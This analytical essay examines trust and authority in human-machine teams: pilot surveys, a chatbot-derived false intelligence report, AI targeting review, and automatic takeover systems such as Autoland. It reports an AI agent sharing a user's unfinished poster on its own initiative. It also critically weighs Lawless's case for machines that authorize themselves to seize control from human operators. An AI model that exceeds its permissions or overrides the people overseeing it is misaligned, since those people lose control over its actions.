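CRUSER says that existing methods such as MIL-STD-882E are not good enough for human-machine teams with advanced autonomy. It says they lack a way to turn a "system-level invariant", something that must stay true of the whole team, into software requirements that engineers can verify. If the invariant is that a drone never fires at an aircraft its pilot has not designated, an engineer can write that rule into the software and try to prove that the drone always follows it. But if the invariant is that the pilot always knows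 what the drone will do next, it depends partly on the pilot's mind, so the drone's software alone cannot guarantee it.

CRUSER also wants clearer lines of responsibility for what machines and teams do, and hoped to contribute to a revised standard, MIL-STD-882F, and to guidance for approvals under the directive. In its short summary, CRUSER asserts the gap without demonstrating it. Its claim that no methods link the two levels is also slightly too strong, because the formal model of the BERT 2 robot connected a requirement about a person and a robot to something a computer could check, although only for a single handover task and a very cooperative person.

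The Pentagon has tried to measure trust itself. In 2023 it set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Army laboratory then began developing standards for testing calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons. In another line of research, operators rate their trust throughout a mission. In early work, these ratings reflected whether operators had accepted, checked or rejected the system's advice. The ratings improve on a questionnaire after landing, but they still can't show whether the trust was deserved.

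Trustworthiness is particularly hard to judge in air combat. An article in Aerospace America called measuring it in complex air combat "more art than science". The article argued that the underlying goal of a dogfighting programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was to learn what would make human pilots trust AI ones.

### What fighter pilots feared

Researchers interviewed 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots at 11 Air Force units about two machines that the pilots did not yet have. One was an automatic air collision avoidance system, which would briefly take control to stop a fighter from hitting another aircraft, as Auto-GCAS does with the ground. The other was an autonomous wingman that would fly itself under a human leader's orders. The pilots read a description of each and then named the biggest barriers to trusting it:

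| | Air collision avoidance | Autonomous wingman |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 pilots | Reliability, data connections, interference | Added workload, reliability, no human decision-maker |
| F-22 pilots | Interference, tactical disadvantage in combat | Added workload, no human decision-maker, adapting to new situations |

Interference is harder to avoid when the hazard is another aircraft rather than the ground, because the other aircraft moves too, and pilots often want to fly close to it to practise dogfights or inspect it for damage. Suppose two pilots plan to pass 150 metres apart. A fighter that starts a 9 g turn can be about 100 metres from its predicted position after 1.5 seconds (½ × 88 × 1.5² ≈ 99). Both aircraft can do this, so they could collide if they turned towards each other. Software that tried to rule out every possible collision 1.5 seconds ahead would therefore interrupt a safe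 pass.

The software could wait longer before acting if the two aircraft shared their flight paths, so the pilots worried about data links and about aircraft without the system. They also feared that an automatic manoeuvre in close formation might steer one fighter into another. Many still saw the system as a useful last resort, provided it was very reliable and almost never interfered.

The objections to the wingman were broader. Fighter pilots feared that leading a drone would add to their already heavy workload in combat. That fear was reasonable, since a single faulty drone took more mental effort to manage in the later simulator experiment with 13 pilots. Pilots also asked who would be accountable for the wingman's decisions, whether an enemy could hack it and whether it might fly into them. But they saw good uses for one, including attacking the most dangerous targets, carrying extra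 weapons and jamming anti-aircraft missile batteries.

Engineers could turn some of these fears into requirements, as they did with the 1.5-second limit for Auto-GCAS. For example, they could limit how many messages a drone sends its leader in a minute, or test how it behaves when the data link fails. But no requirement can supply the human decision-maker that the drone lacks, so the Air Force has to decide which decisions the leader keeps. The pilots seemed to want a wingman that would think like a human, while the researchers thought it wiser to divide the work between human and machine according to what each does best.

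The pilots were reacting to a written description, so some of their answers may reflect uncertainty about an idea that was still vague. After the interviews, most could talk to an expert on the collision avoidance system, who showed some of them a video of a successful high-speed test. Their trust rose almost at once. This is only an anecdote, but it is slightly worrying, because one video can't show how often the system fails. The researchers recommended showing pilots failures as well as successes.

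### Uncrewed wingmen in 2026

By November 2026, Collaborative Combat Aircraft, autonomous drone wingmen, had taken directives from an F-22 pilot and flown in formation, but only in tests and exercises. These provide more evidence about whether the drones can do the job than about whether pilots would rely on them under fire.

The programme's supporters mostly expect trust to come from experience. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July 2026 that simulations and exercises would be key to building it. TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* quotes Mark Jbeily, a Navy tactics instructor, who thinks pilots will have to trust a drone as much as they trust a human wingman. That is a high standard. A 2022 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute describes aviators as continually assessing crewmates and aircraft until they get a "warm and fuzzy"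 feeling that both will perform predictably.

A pilot can assess a human colleague over years of shared flights, and the colleague stays recognisably the same person, but a drone may behave differently after its next software update. Pilots would also need experience of the situations in which the drone performs badly, and exercises probably include those least often.

Some pilots may be too forgiving of a machine teammate at first. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as something like parents to a developing machine. They would feel responsible for its behaviour, and might still trust it after an unethical act while it was learning. Once they thought it had matured, they would probably lose trust in it over the same act. They would then want to understand how it had reached its decision, but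 doubted whether they could. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, but if it is common, trust ratings from early exercises will be too high, because pilots will be excusing mistakes that they would not excuse in service.

Experience alone may not be enough for armed forces to use AI more widely. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before leaders and operators are comfortable with AI agents. Even a pilot who trusts a drone can't use it in ways the mission's rules forbid.

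### The false report about a Chinese ship

The pilots worried about trusting a machine before it deserved their trust, and people elsewhere in the military seem to have made that mistake in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept it.

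The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how the mistake spread:

1. The analyst asked a chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its cargo list.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.
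4. The report circulated, armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation.

The third step may have mattered as much as the second. Unlike a rough chatbot answer, which looks like it needs checking, a report in the usual format looks as though someone has already checked it. Later readers could not tell from the report's appearance that its central claim came from a machine.

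CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon and the command did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. Citing CNN's reporting, Torres (2026), in *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel*, adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and that younger analysts tend to rely on such tools uncritically. The sources may be right about the younger analysts, but nobody seems to have measured this.

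In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, says there have always been bad intelligence officers who failed to question where their data came from. AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder for anyone to see the sources. CNN found that military organisations used different tools with different safety procedures and had no single standard for verifying the tools' output. An analyst could therefore skip verification without breaking any common rule.

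### What human approval is worth

The usual answer to such dangers is to have a person approve any use of force. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a computer warning of an American missile launch, judged it false and did not report it as an attack. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

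The case of the Chinese ship also partly supports requiring human approval. People stopped the operation, which they could not have done if the system had gone straight from the chatbot's answer to an attack. Approval also makes a named person responsible, which gives that person a reason to be careful and investigators a starting point. Commanders are responsible anyway, so they have good reason to insist on approval.

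How much protection human review gives depends on what the reviewer can see. Suppose three officials review a report in turn, and each would miss a false one 20% of the time. If they check different evidence and their mistakes are independent, a false report gets past all three 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If they all read the same polished document and would all be fooled by the same things, it gets past them 20% of the time, and the second and third reviews add nothing. The officials who stopped the boarding had gone back to the original intelligence. Petrov also had grounds for doubt outside the computer, since the warning showed only a handful of missiles and ground radar had not confirmed them.

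The bombing of a primary school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war suggests what can happen when approvers lack such evidence. Keating gives the toll as more than 150 dead, mostly children, and says outdated data was the likely cause. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found the central failures were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not exchange information. A person had apparently recognised the building as a school, but the warning did not stop the strike. It is still uncertain how far the AI targeting software contributed.

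Volume makes careful approval harder. American forces struck about 1,000 targets that day. If two people spent half an hour on each, the reviews would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts. A large military could manage that, particularly if it prepared the list weeks ahead, but an old review is of little use if the building has changed since. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972* that soldiers in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a targeting system that was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The Israeli military has disputed the magazine's description of how it uses AI.

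Sometimes there is no time for a review. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports the views of Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes anti-drone weapons. When a swarm attacks, an officer has seconds to choose a weapon. Hiatt wants people to approve the system's actions at first, and eventually to start the process and then step outside it. Epirus would benefit from selling such systems, but the point about speed is fair. A person who can only press "yes" before the drones arrive delays the response and takes the blame, but adds little judgement.

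Requiring human approval therefore makes the most sense when people have time to look at separate evidence and can realistically refuse. Both conditions hold for boarding a ship, but often neither does for shooting down a swarm. After Minab, Palantir changed its targeting software to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. This should catch some outdated data, but it could also make the people who approve targets less inclined to check for themselves.

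The military could measure how well approval works by occasionally planting false reports in exercises and counting how many the approvers stop. The senators asked inspectors general to investigate the ship and the school, and to find out whether AI-enabled targeting had other significant failures that the public had not heard about.

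## When should the machine take control from the person?

Human approval protects people only if the human is awake, well and trying to do the job. Lawless wants machines that can step in when these conditions aren't met, and he thinks researchers overlook this need. In *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)* (2020), he described keeping humans "in the loop" as the preferred approach in systems engineering.

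Lawless (2019), in *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams*, argued that a machine that knows its own part in a team also knows what its human teammate should be doing, so it can act when the human does something else. One of his examples was a train driver who gets distracted as the train speeds into a bend. Another was a US submarine captain who surfaced rapidly in 2001 as a demonstration for visitors and struck a Japanese vessel, killing nine people aboard it.

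Since 2014, Auto-GCAS has been taking control of F-16s to pull them away from the ground, so engineers have not neglected such machines as much as Lawless suggests. But Auto-GCAS acts for only a few seconds in one kind of emergency, and the pilot can override it. The two examples Lawless gave in 2024, a suicidal co-pilot and a pilot who ejected, would need machines with much more authority.

### The Germanwings descent

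On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. BEA's *Final Report* (2016), by the French air accident investigator, concluded that the co-pilot had crashed it deliberately. The flight recorders give the timing:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 min 42 s | The captain leaves the cockpit |
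| 10 min 13 s | The co-pilot changes the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet |
| 7 min 19 s | A controller asks about the aircraft's altitude and gets no answer |
| 6 min 35 s | Someone outside presses the buzzer to enter the cockpit |
| 1 min 36 s | Violent blows on the cockpit door begin |
| 25 s | An automatic warning tells the pilot to pull up |

The autopilot stayed on throughout and flew the descent the co-pilot had selected. Software could have compared his target altitude with a terrain map and rejected it ten minutes before the crash, without assessing his state of mind. BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) notes that he had selected similar altitudes on the previous flight, with no effect because the aircraft was already in a normal descent.

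The Germanwings crash supports Lawless's claim that a machine could have recognised the danger in time, but it gives less support to his claim that the technology to deal with it already existed. A system like Auto-GCAS would probably have failed because the co-pilot could have overridden it. The aircraft would have had to lock him out and then either land itself or let someone else take over. Lawless suggests a "safe flying mode" until the authorities on the ground could take control. Autopilots could already hold a safe altitude, but he gives no example of a secure way for people on the ground to take over an airliner.

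The cockpit door shows why a lockout is risky. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required reinforced doors to keep attackers out, and in 2015 a suicidal co-pilot used one to lock out the captain. BEA considered designs that would let a pilot back in, such as fingerprint access, but recommended none of them because it judged attacks from the cabin to be the greater threat. Remote control of an airliner has a similar weakness, because a system that can lock out a suicidal pilot could also be used against a pilot who is flying safely.

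BEA instead concentrated on keeping unfit pilots off the flight deck. The co-pilot had consulted several doctors, one of whom diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash, but none told the aviation authorities. The rules relied on pilots to report their own illness, which works badly when the illness affects their judgement and reporting it could end their careers. BEA made eleven recommendations, which covered medical checks, confidentiality, loss of income and support from other pilots, but it did not recommend building aircraft that could overrule their crews.

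### The F-35 that flew on

On 17 September 2023, a Marine Corps pilot was trying to land an F-35B in cloud at Charleston, South Carolina, when an electrical fault knocked out his main radio and some of his displays. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Command Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the F-35 Mishap* (2024), his helmet display, which he relied on for basic flight information, went out three times. The jet did not seem to respond when he ordered it to convert from its vertical-landing mode to ordinary flight. At about 1,900 feet, unable to see the ground and unsure which instruments to trust, he decided the jet was out of control. The flight manual's procedure for that emergency was to eject, and he did so about 40 seconds after the fault.

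The jet was still carrying out his command, and a standby display was showing accurate data. The jet finished converting without him and flew for another 11 minutes and 21 seconds before crashing 64 nautical miles from the airfield. Investigators attributed the crash to pilot error, but they called the conditions extremely challenging and found no dereliction of duty. The pilot had 2,822 flight hours, but only 32 in the F-35B.

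Lawless cites this as a case of a "dysfunctional" human, which is unfair to the pilot. He was not ill or reckless, and he reached the wrong conclusion partly because the machine's displays had failed. ABC News' *Pilot error blamed for crash of military jet* adds that the military blacked out the exact nature of the electrical fault in the public version, so outsiders can't judge how much the design contributed.

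It is hard to see what the machine should have taken over before the pilot ejected. Software that blocked the ejection seat whenever it calculated that the jet was flyable would kill the pilot if the calculation was wrong. A clear message that the conversion was under way might have been enough to keep him from ejecting.

The case for machine control is much stronger after the ejection, because no pilot was left to overrule. Lawless describes the jet as flying "unguided". Its automatic flight controls kept it steady, but nothing was setting its course. Software with a working source of navigation data could have steered it towards the sea or empty land. The crash damaged only trees and crops, partly by luck.

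### How Emergency Autoland works

Garmin, a maker of aviation electronics, designed a system for emergencies in which the pilot can't fly at all. The Air Current, an aviation news site, traces the idea to a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure. The pilots stopped answering controllers, and the jet flew on for nearly four hours before crashing, killing all six people aboard, including the golfer Payne Stewart.

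Emergency Autoland works in six steps:

1. A pilot or passenger presses a button. The system can also start by itself if the pilot does nothing for a certain time, or after a loss of cabin pressure has triggered an automatic emergency descent.
2. The autopilot and automatic throttle hold the aircraft level, or make it climb if there is high ground nearby.
3. Software chooses an airport, based on factors such as runway size, wind and rain, and works out a route.
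4. A synthetic voice broadcasts the aircraft's position and plans by radio and reports "pilot incapacitation".
5. Near the airport, the system lowers the flaps and landing gear.
6. It lands the aircraft, keeps it on the runway's centreline, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

Autoland has only one attempt at landing, because it can't abandon a bad approach and go around. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) reports that Autoland also doesn't work if the aircraft has mechanical problems, runs out of fuel or has jammed flight controls.

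Airliners have been able to land themselves for decades, but they need two or three copies of critical equipment and suitably equipped airports. Garmin thought meeting all of those requirements would make its automatic landing system too expensive for small aircraft. It persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to relax some of them, because a small aircraft with no pilot able to fly it would probably crash without the system. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has said which requirements were relaxed. The FAA certified the system in 2020.

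This argument holds only if the pilot is incapacitated. Suppose, using invented figures, that Autoland crashes on one landing in 100 and a fit crew would crash in one out of 10,000 similar emergencies. An unconscious pilot who would almost certainly have died without Autoland has a 99% chance of surviving with it. But a fit crew who used it would be 100 times more likely to crash than if they had flown the aircraft themselves, unless they took over when it went wrong. How safe such a machine has to be therefore depends on whether the pilot can still fly.

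### The landing of 20 December 2025

The first real emergency tested that assumption. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland started by itself, flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely.

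On the way, its synthetic voice told controllers that the pilot was incapacitated. Early news reports repeated this, including one by ABC News, which later corrected its report. AOPA, an American association for aircraft owners and pilots, published a still from a fire department video that shows the aircraft's two occupants standing beside it after getting out on their own.

The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that both pilots had been fit throughout and had chosen to leave the system on. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes the company's reasons for their choice: they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, they didn't know why it had lost pressure, and Autoland was "all-or-nothing". The company said the pilots had been ready to take over if the system malfunctioned.

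The FAA opened an investigation, and the NTSB said it was gathering information to decide whether to do the same. Neither seems to have published findings by early December 2026. The facts about the crew therefore come mostly from their employer, which has an interest in defending them. However, the video and a radio call from one of the pilots support the employer's statement that they were conscious.

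The system had started because the cabin pressure really was too low, but it could not detect that the pilots were fit and wanted it to continue. The crew could correct its message only by cancelling the landing. They couldn't change radio frequency without cancelling either, so they could speak only on the emergency channel. The airport's controller treated the aircraft as having no radio and cleared it to land on any runway.

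The pilots may not have known enough about Autoland to supervise it. The Air Current found that the flight manual's supplement described the system only in general terms and did not mention that it can't go around. It was also unclear whether any operator had formal training or procedures for using it with a conscious crew. Someone who doesn't know a system's limits will have trouble recognising when to take over from it.

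Garmin had designed the system mainly for frightened passengers alone at the controls, so it gave them a touchscreen for talking to air traffic controllers and kept them away from the button that disconnects the autopilot. Phil Straub, who runs its aviation division, says the company is learning from the flight. A fairly simple improvement would be a button that lets a conscious crew correct the radio message and choose their own frequency while keeping the automatic landing.

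Garmin had good reason to leave the crew out of its design. Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told The Air Current that automating a whole function is generally safer because it reduces the errors that occur when people and machines interact. In 1992, for example, a pilot probably caused an Air Inter Airbus to crash by setting the wrong autopilot mode, and 87 people died. But aviation law still makes the pilot in command responsible for the flight. According to The Air Current, if the King Air had crashed, people would almost certainly have blamed its pilots for using Autoland, whether or not the pilots had the information to supervise it.

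### When the software is wrong

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the opposite danger. The Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after the aircraft's software pushed the nose down in response to false sensor readings.

NYU Stern's *Machines Make Mistakes*, a comment written before investigators had established the causes, said early evidence pointed to an automated anti-stall feature that even experienced pilots didn't know well enough. It asked how designers could let people regain control when such a feature goes wrong.

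The software had no function for judging whether the pilots were fit. But a system that did judge them, using the same false reading, would probably have made matters worse. Pulling the nose up is a dangerous mistake when an aircraft is about to stall, so the pilots' correct response would have looked like evidence of confusion, and pulling harder would have seemed to confirm it. A machine that takes control whenever a person's actions conflict with its data needs a way to detect when the data are wrong.

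Boeing later changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how often the software could act. A second sensor helps when the first one is faulty, but it would not have helped in the King Air. More pressure sensors would also have shown that the cabin had lost pressure, but none could have detected that the pilots had their masks on and were thinking clearly.

### Why most takeovers could be unnecessary

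Even a very accurate detector will usually be wrong when it is looking for something rare enough. Suppose that a pilot becomes incapacitated on one flight in 100,000. A detector catches 99% of these cases, and it gives a false alarm on one in every 10,000 flights with a fit pilot. Over 10 million flights, the average results are:

| | Machine takes over | Machine does not take over |
|---|---|---|
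| Pilot incapacitated | 99 | 1 |
| Pilot fit | 1,000 | 9,998,900 |

The machine takes over 1,099 times, but only 99 of those pilots need it, or about 9%. If *p* is the share of flights with an incapacitated pilot, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the rate of false alarms, then:

share of takeovers that are justified = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Catching every incapacitated pilot would hardly change the result. Reducing false alarms changes it a great deal:

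| False alarms | Justified takeovers |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 flights | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 flights | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million flights | 91% |

These rates are hypothetical, and a single real activation, with a fit crew, says very little about the true ones.

A machine may still be worth having even if 91% of its takeovers are unnecessary. If each of the 99 justified takeovers prevents a crash, the machine prevents more crashes than it causes as long as fewer than about one in ten of the 1,000 unnecessary takeovers ends in one. It is reasonable to assume a rate that low for a small aircraft with one pilot, since a fit pilot can usually cancel the takeover.

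The case for automatic takeover is much weaker on an airliner, which has a second pilot. If that pilot would land safely in 99 of every 100 such emergencies, takeovers would save only about one aircraft in 10 million flights. The machine would then do more harm than good if more than about one in 1,000 unnecessary takeovers caused a crash. The same detector could therefore be worth buying for the owner of a King Air but not for an airline.

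### Override, confirmation and testing

Letting pilots override the machine stops most unnecessary takeovers but few justified ones. If 99% of the fit pilots in the example cancel, only ten unnecessary takeovers continue. The 99 justified ones also continue, because an unconscious pilot can't press the button, so about 91% of the remaining takeovers are justified. The override fails when a pilot who is confused but still conscious, perhaps from lack of oxygen, cancels a takeover that would have saved them.

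With **confirmation**, the machine prompts the person before it acts. It might sound an alert and take over only if nobody responds within 20 seconds. There is enough time for this at cruising height, but Auto-GCAS has to act too quickly to wait for a response. Pressing a button shows only that someone is conscious, so a stricter check might require the pilot to read back a number or set a new heading.

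The machine could also look for a second, independent sign of incapacitation. Suppose 95% of incapacitated pilots stop answering the radio, but only 1% of fit ones do. Requiring both signs leaves about 94 justified takeovers and ten unnecessary ones. This improvement depends on the signs being independent, and they often aren't. A crew dealing with a loss of pressure may be too busy to answer the radio, so both signs could appear when the pilots are fit.

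These choices affect what engineers have to test. They can measure detection in a few hundred simulator runs, with volunteers acting as if they had collapsed. False alarms take far longer to measure. Using the formula RAND applied to road deaths, engineers would need 3 million ordinary flights without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. Garmin says more than 1,700 aircraft have its Autoland system. If each made 200 flights a year, this would take almost nine years.

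Early on, engineers could run the detector on ordinary flights without connecting it to the controls, and record when it would have taken over. They would also need to test how quickly fit pilots notice a false alarm, whether they can cancel the takeover, and whether they can supervise the machine if they let it continue. Judging by the King Air flight, the designers gave those questions less attention than the landing.

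### Unconscious, mistaken or malicious

A person's consent to a takeover is different from the authority to order one. Consent is the person's own agreement that the machine may act. Authority is the right to decide who controls the aircraft, which aviation rules normally give to the pilot in command. How the two apply depends on what is wrong with the pilot:

| | Incapacitated | Mistaken | Malicious |
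|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Learjet, 1999 | F-35, 2023 | Germanwings, 2015 |
| What the pilot wants | To survive | To survive, but has the facts wrong | To crash |
| Can the pilot consent in advance? | Yes | Yes, for specific emergencies | Their consent is beside the point |
| Should the pilot be able to override? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Who can authorise the takeover? | The pilot beforehand, or a passenger | The pilot beforehand | The airline or the state |

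With an incapacitated pilot, the machine overrules nobody. Almost any pilot would agree beforehand to an automatic landing if they passed out.

A pilot who seems mistaken is awake, still in command and may be right. Advance consent works here if the emergency is narrowly defined and everyone wants the same outcome, as with F-16 pilots who leave Auto-GCAS on because they don't want to hit the ground. It works less well as a general permission for the machine to step in whenever it calculates that the pilot is wrong, because that permission would have applied to the pilots of the 737 MAX airliners. Giving a mistaken pilot information is often better than taking control, and the F-35 pilot probably needed information most.

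If the pilot is malicious, someone else has to authorize the takeover. The Germanwings passengers would surely have approved of one, but they had no way to order it. The machine would also have to work without the override that filters out false alarms. If a pilot tries to crash on one flight in 10 million, a detector as good as the one in the example would lock out about 1,000 innocent pilots for every guilty one, and none of them could cancel the lockout.

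A fixed limit on what the aircraft will do removes the need to diagnose the pilot. For example, an autopilot could refuse any target altitude below the terrain ahead. That would have blocked the setting the Germanwings co-pilot used, and it would rarely get in a good pilot's way. But he could still have switched off the autopilot and flown down by hand. Extending the limit to manual flight would make it harder to evade but also more dangerous, because a pilot whose engines have failed may have to land in a field or a river.

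### The bet

In September 2019, *AI Magazine* published a bet between Lawless and Mittu in its "AI Bookie" column, titled *Will a Self-Authorizing AI-Based System Take Control from a Human Operator?* In an article later that year, Lawless described his side of the bet, which was that within five years an autonomous machine would prevent an accident by taking control from a "misbehaving" human operator.

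The five years ended in 2024, and no result seems to have been published. Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, who organised the column, explained in *Betting on bets* that they settled bets by counting how many papers at major AI conferences supported each side. That measures what researchers think, which is a strange way to decide whether a machine prevented an accident.

The outcome of the bet also depends on its wording. Auto-GCAS had already saved disoriented and unconscious pilots before the bet began, so Lawless could have won at once if those pilots counted as misbehaving. The King Air landing came a year too late and involved a crew who were doing their jobs. "Self-authorizing" is even harder to define. Auto-GCAS and Autoland both take control without the pilot's permission, but people decided in advance when they may do so, and regulators or the military approved those conditions. Neither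 system qualifies if the term means a machine that gives itself a power nobody approved, and an airline would have good reason not to buy such a machine.

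## Can the technical problems be solved without the social ones?

Lawless's claim could mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is not necessarily evidence for the others:

| Reading | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | A working machine does little good if people refuse to use or allow it | Machines that people distrust but use anyway, with the full benefit |
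| Specification | Engineers can't write a complete specification without judging what people need and will accept | A complete specification derived from technical facts alone |
| Testing | Tests that ignore how people's trust changes give wrong answers about the team | Tests of that kind that keep predicting correctly how teams perform in service |

### A machine that people refuse

The premises of the acceptance reading are that users, regulators or voters can refuse a machine and that their decision depends on more than how well it works. Both were true when California suspended Cruise's permits partly because officials thought the company had misled them.

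People can also partly refuse a machine without switching it off. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied Team Agent, an AI agent that reads a team's chats and documents and can file bug reports or schedule meetings on its own initiative. More than 20 teams at a large technology company used it, and the researchers interviewed 17 people. The agent posted a link to one participant's unfinished poster, which was in the team's folder, before the participant was ready to show anyone. Some participants kept using the agent but moved sensitive conversations about hiring to places where it couldn't read them, withholding information it might have needed.

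An employer or an army can order people to use a machine. If teams under such orders got the full benefit from machines they distrusted, the acceptance reading would be wrong. The interviews suggest that they don't, since forced adoption made people less willing to use the agent, but a sample of 17 people is too small to show how common that is.

A more serious weakness is that a machine can be technically finished and still be unpopular, which an engineer could call a purely political problem. But public refusal also deprives engineers of evidence. Topcu and colleagues describe a "chicken-or-egg dilemma" in which autonomous systems need proper assurance before anyone can deploy them at scale, but completing that assurance requires deploying them at scale. The public partly decides how many cars may use the roads, and this affects how long testing takes. RAND's 275 million test miles would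 take 100 cars 12.5 years, but 10,000 cars could drive them in about six and a half weeks.

### Limits that measurement can't supply

The specification reading starts with how engineers verify a system, which is by checking it against a written specification. For a safety-critical team, that specification has to include limits, such as how often the team may fail or how early the machine may step in. Measurements can show what a design achieves, but someone has to decide what is good enough. Auto-GCAS's 1.5-second limit was based on what fighter pilots found comfortable, and Parliament set the standard for British self-driving cars as that of a careful and competent driver.

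Engineers can sometimes solve a technical problem without settling the social one. If a drone has one collision in a million flying hours and the strictest limit anyone proposes is one in 100,000, they don't need to know exactly what the public would accept. But they do need to know what people would accept when two things people want conflict. A detector that catches more unconscious pilots also interrupts more healthy ones, and testing can't determine how many interruptions one rescue is worth.

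This argument is strong, but it shows only that somebody has to make a judgement. A general or a standards committee could make it without asking the public, and engineers could then verify the system against it. Lawless must also assume that such people will choose badly if they ignore users and the public. That seems likely when they know little about the conditions of use, but it is a claim about particular committees and generals, not about verification.

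Topcu and colleagues add that the acceptable level of assurance will change as people learn about the benefits and risks of autonomy. A specification can therefore become outdated even if the machine and its surroundings stay the same.

### Teams that do worse than their members

The testing reading is based on the assumptions that a team's results depend on when people rely on the machine, and that people change their habits as they get to know it. If so, an engineer who assumes those habits stay the same will misjudge the team's results, as in the earlier calculation where a machine became ten times as reliable but its team improved much less.

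The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) reports that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists often overrode the AI when it was confident, and often gave up their own better judgement when the AI was uncertain.

Suppose, in an invented version, that a radiologist and an AI each read 100 scans. The AI is confident about 70 of them and unsure about 30:

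| Who decides | Right when the AI is confident | Right when the AI is unsure | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| AI alone | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| AI when confident, radiologist otherwise | 63 | 24 | 87 |
| Radiologist when the AI is confident, AI otherwise | 56 | 15 | 71 |

Separate tests would give scores of 80 and 78 but wouldn't show that the two together might get 87 or 71. Working together can produce the better result. In *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, McCarthy (2024) cites a 2019 study by Duros and colleagues on identifying chemical compounds with certain properties. Chemists were right about 66% of the time and the machine about 72%, but the machine reached about 76% when the chemists' intuition guided which data it gathered. McCarthy adds that there have been few measurable examples like this.

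This reading bears most directly on engineering because it concerns the test results themselves. But it doesn't apply to a driverless taxi that nobody supervises, and it applies more to users than to the public. The opinions of people outside the team affect its test results only if those opinions change how the people in the team behave.

### Lawless's entropy theory

In the 2024 paper, Lawless sums up his general theory of teams in one formula:

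SEP × MEP ≥ C

In physics, entropy production is roughly the rate at which a process turns useful energy into disorder, such as waste heat. Lawless applies the idea to groups of people. Structural entropy production (SEP) represents the energy a team spends holding itself together. His examples of waste include teammates who constantly fight and a married couple who dislike each other but are still raising children. Maximum entropy production (MEP) represents the team's greatest possible performance, and C is a constant. Lawless argues that the best teams spend as little energy as possible holding themselves together, which leaves more for their work.

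The formula doesn't quite express this idea. If C is 12, a team with an SEP of 2 must have an MEP of at least 6, and a team with an SEP of 4 must have an MEP of at least 3. Low waste would therefore guarantee high performance, but Lawless writes only that such a team "has a chance" of it. The formula also doesn't limit how well a wasteful team can perform, since an SEP of 4 and an MEP of 10 satisfy it.

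If a team's energy supply were fixed, the formula would be different. A team that has 10 units and uses 4 on its structure has at most 6 left for its work, so MEP ≤ 10 − SEP. The paper gives no value for C and no units, so a reader can't use its formula to check any particular team.

Lawless bases the formula on a similarity he sees between interdependent people and entangled quantum particles, whose states are linked. He thinks social scientists have missed the effect because their usual methods treat observations as independent. That criticism is fair for some methods, but it doesn't show that quantum physics offers a better one.

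His measurements come from companies, armed forces and countries:

- He compared the number of people that the world's largest oil producers employed to do the same work, and treated the excess as redundancy. He found more of it in less free countries, and then found the same pattern in the largest militaries.
- Using United Nations data on the Middle East and North Africa, he found that countries with better-educated people were freer and more innovative, and had less corruption.
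- For countries with large economies, he compared GDP with the time needed to start a business, energy use per person, freedom and innovation.

None of these is a human-machine team, and other explanations are easy to find. A state oil company may hire more people than it needs because the government wants to create jobs. A rich country can afford both good schools and more research.

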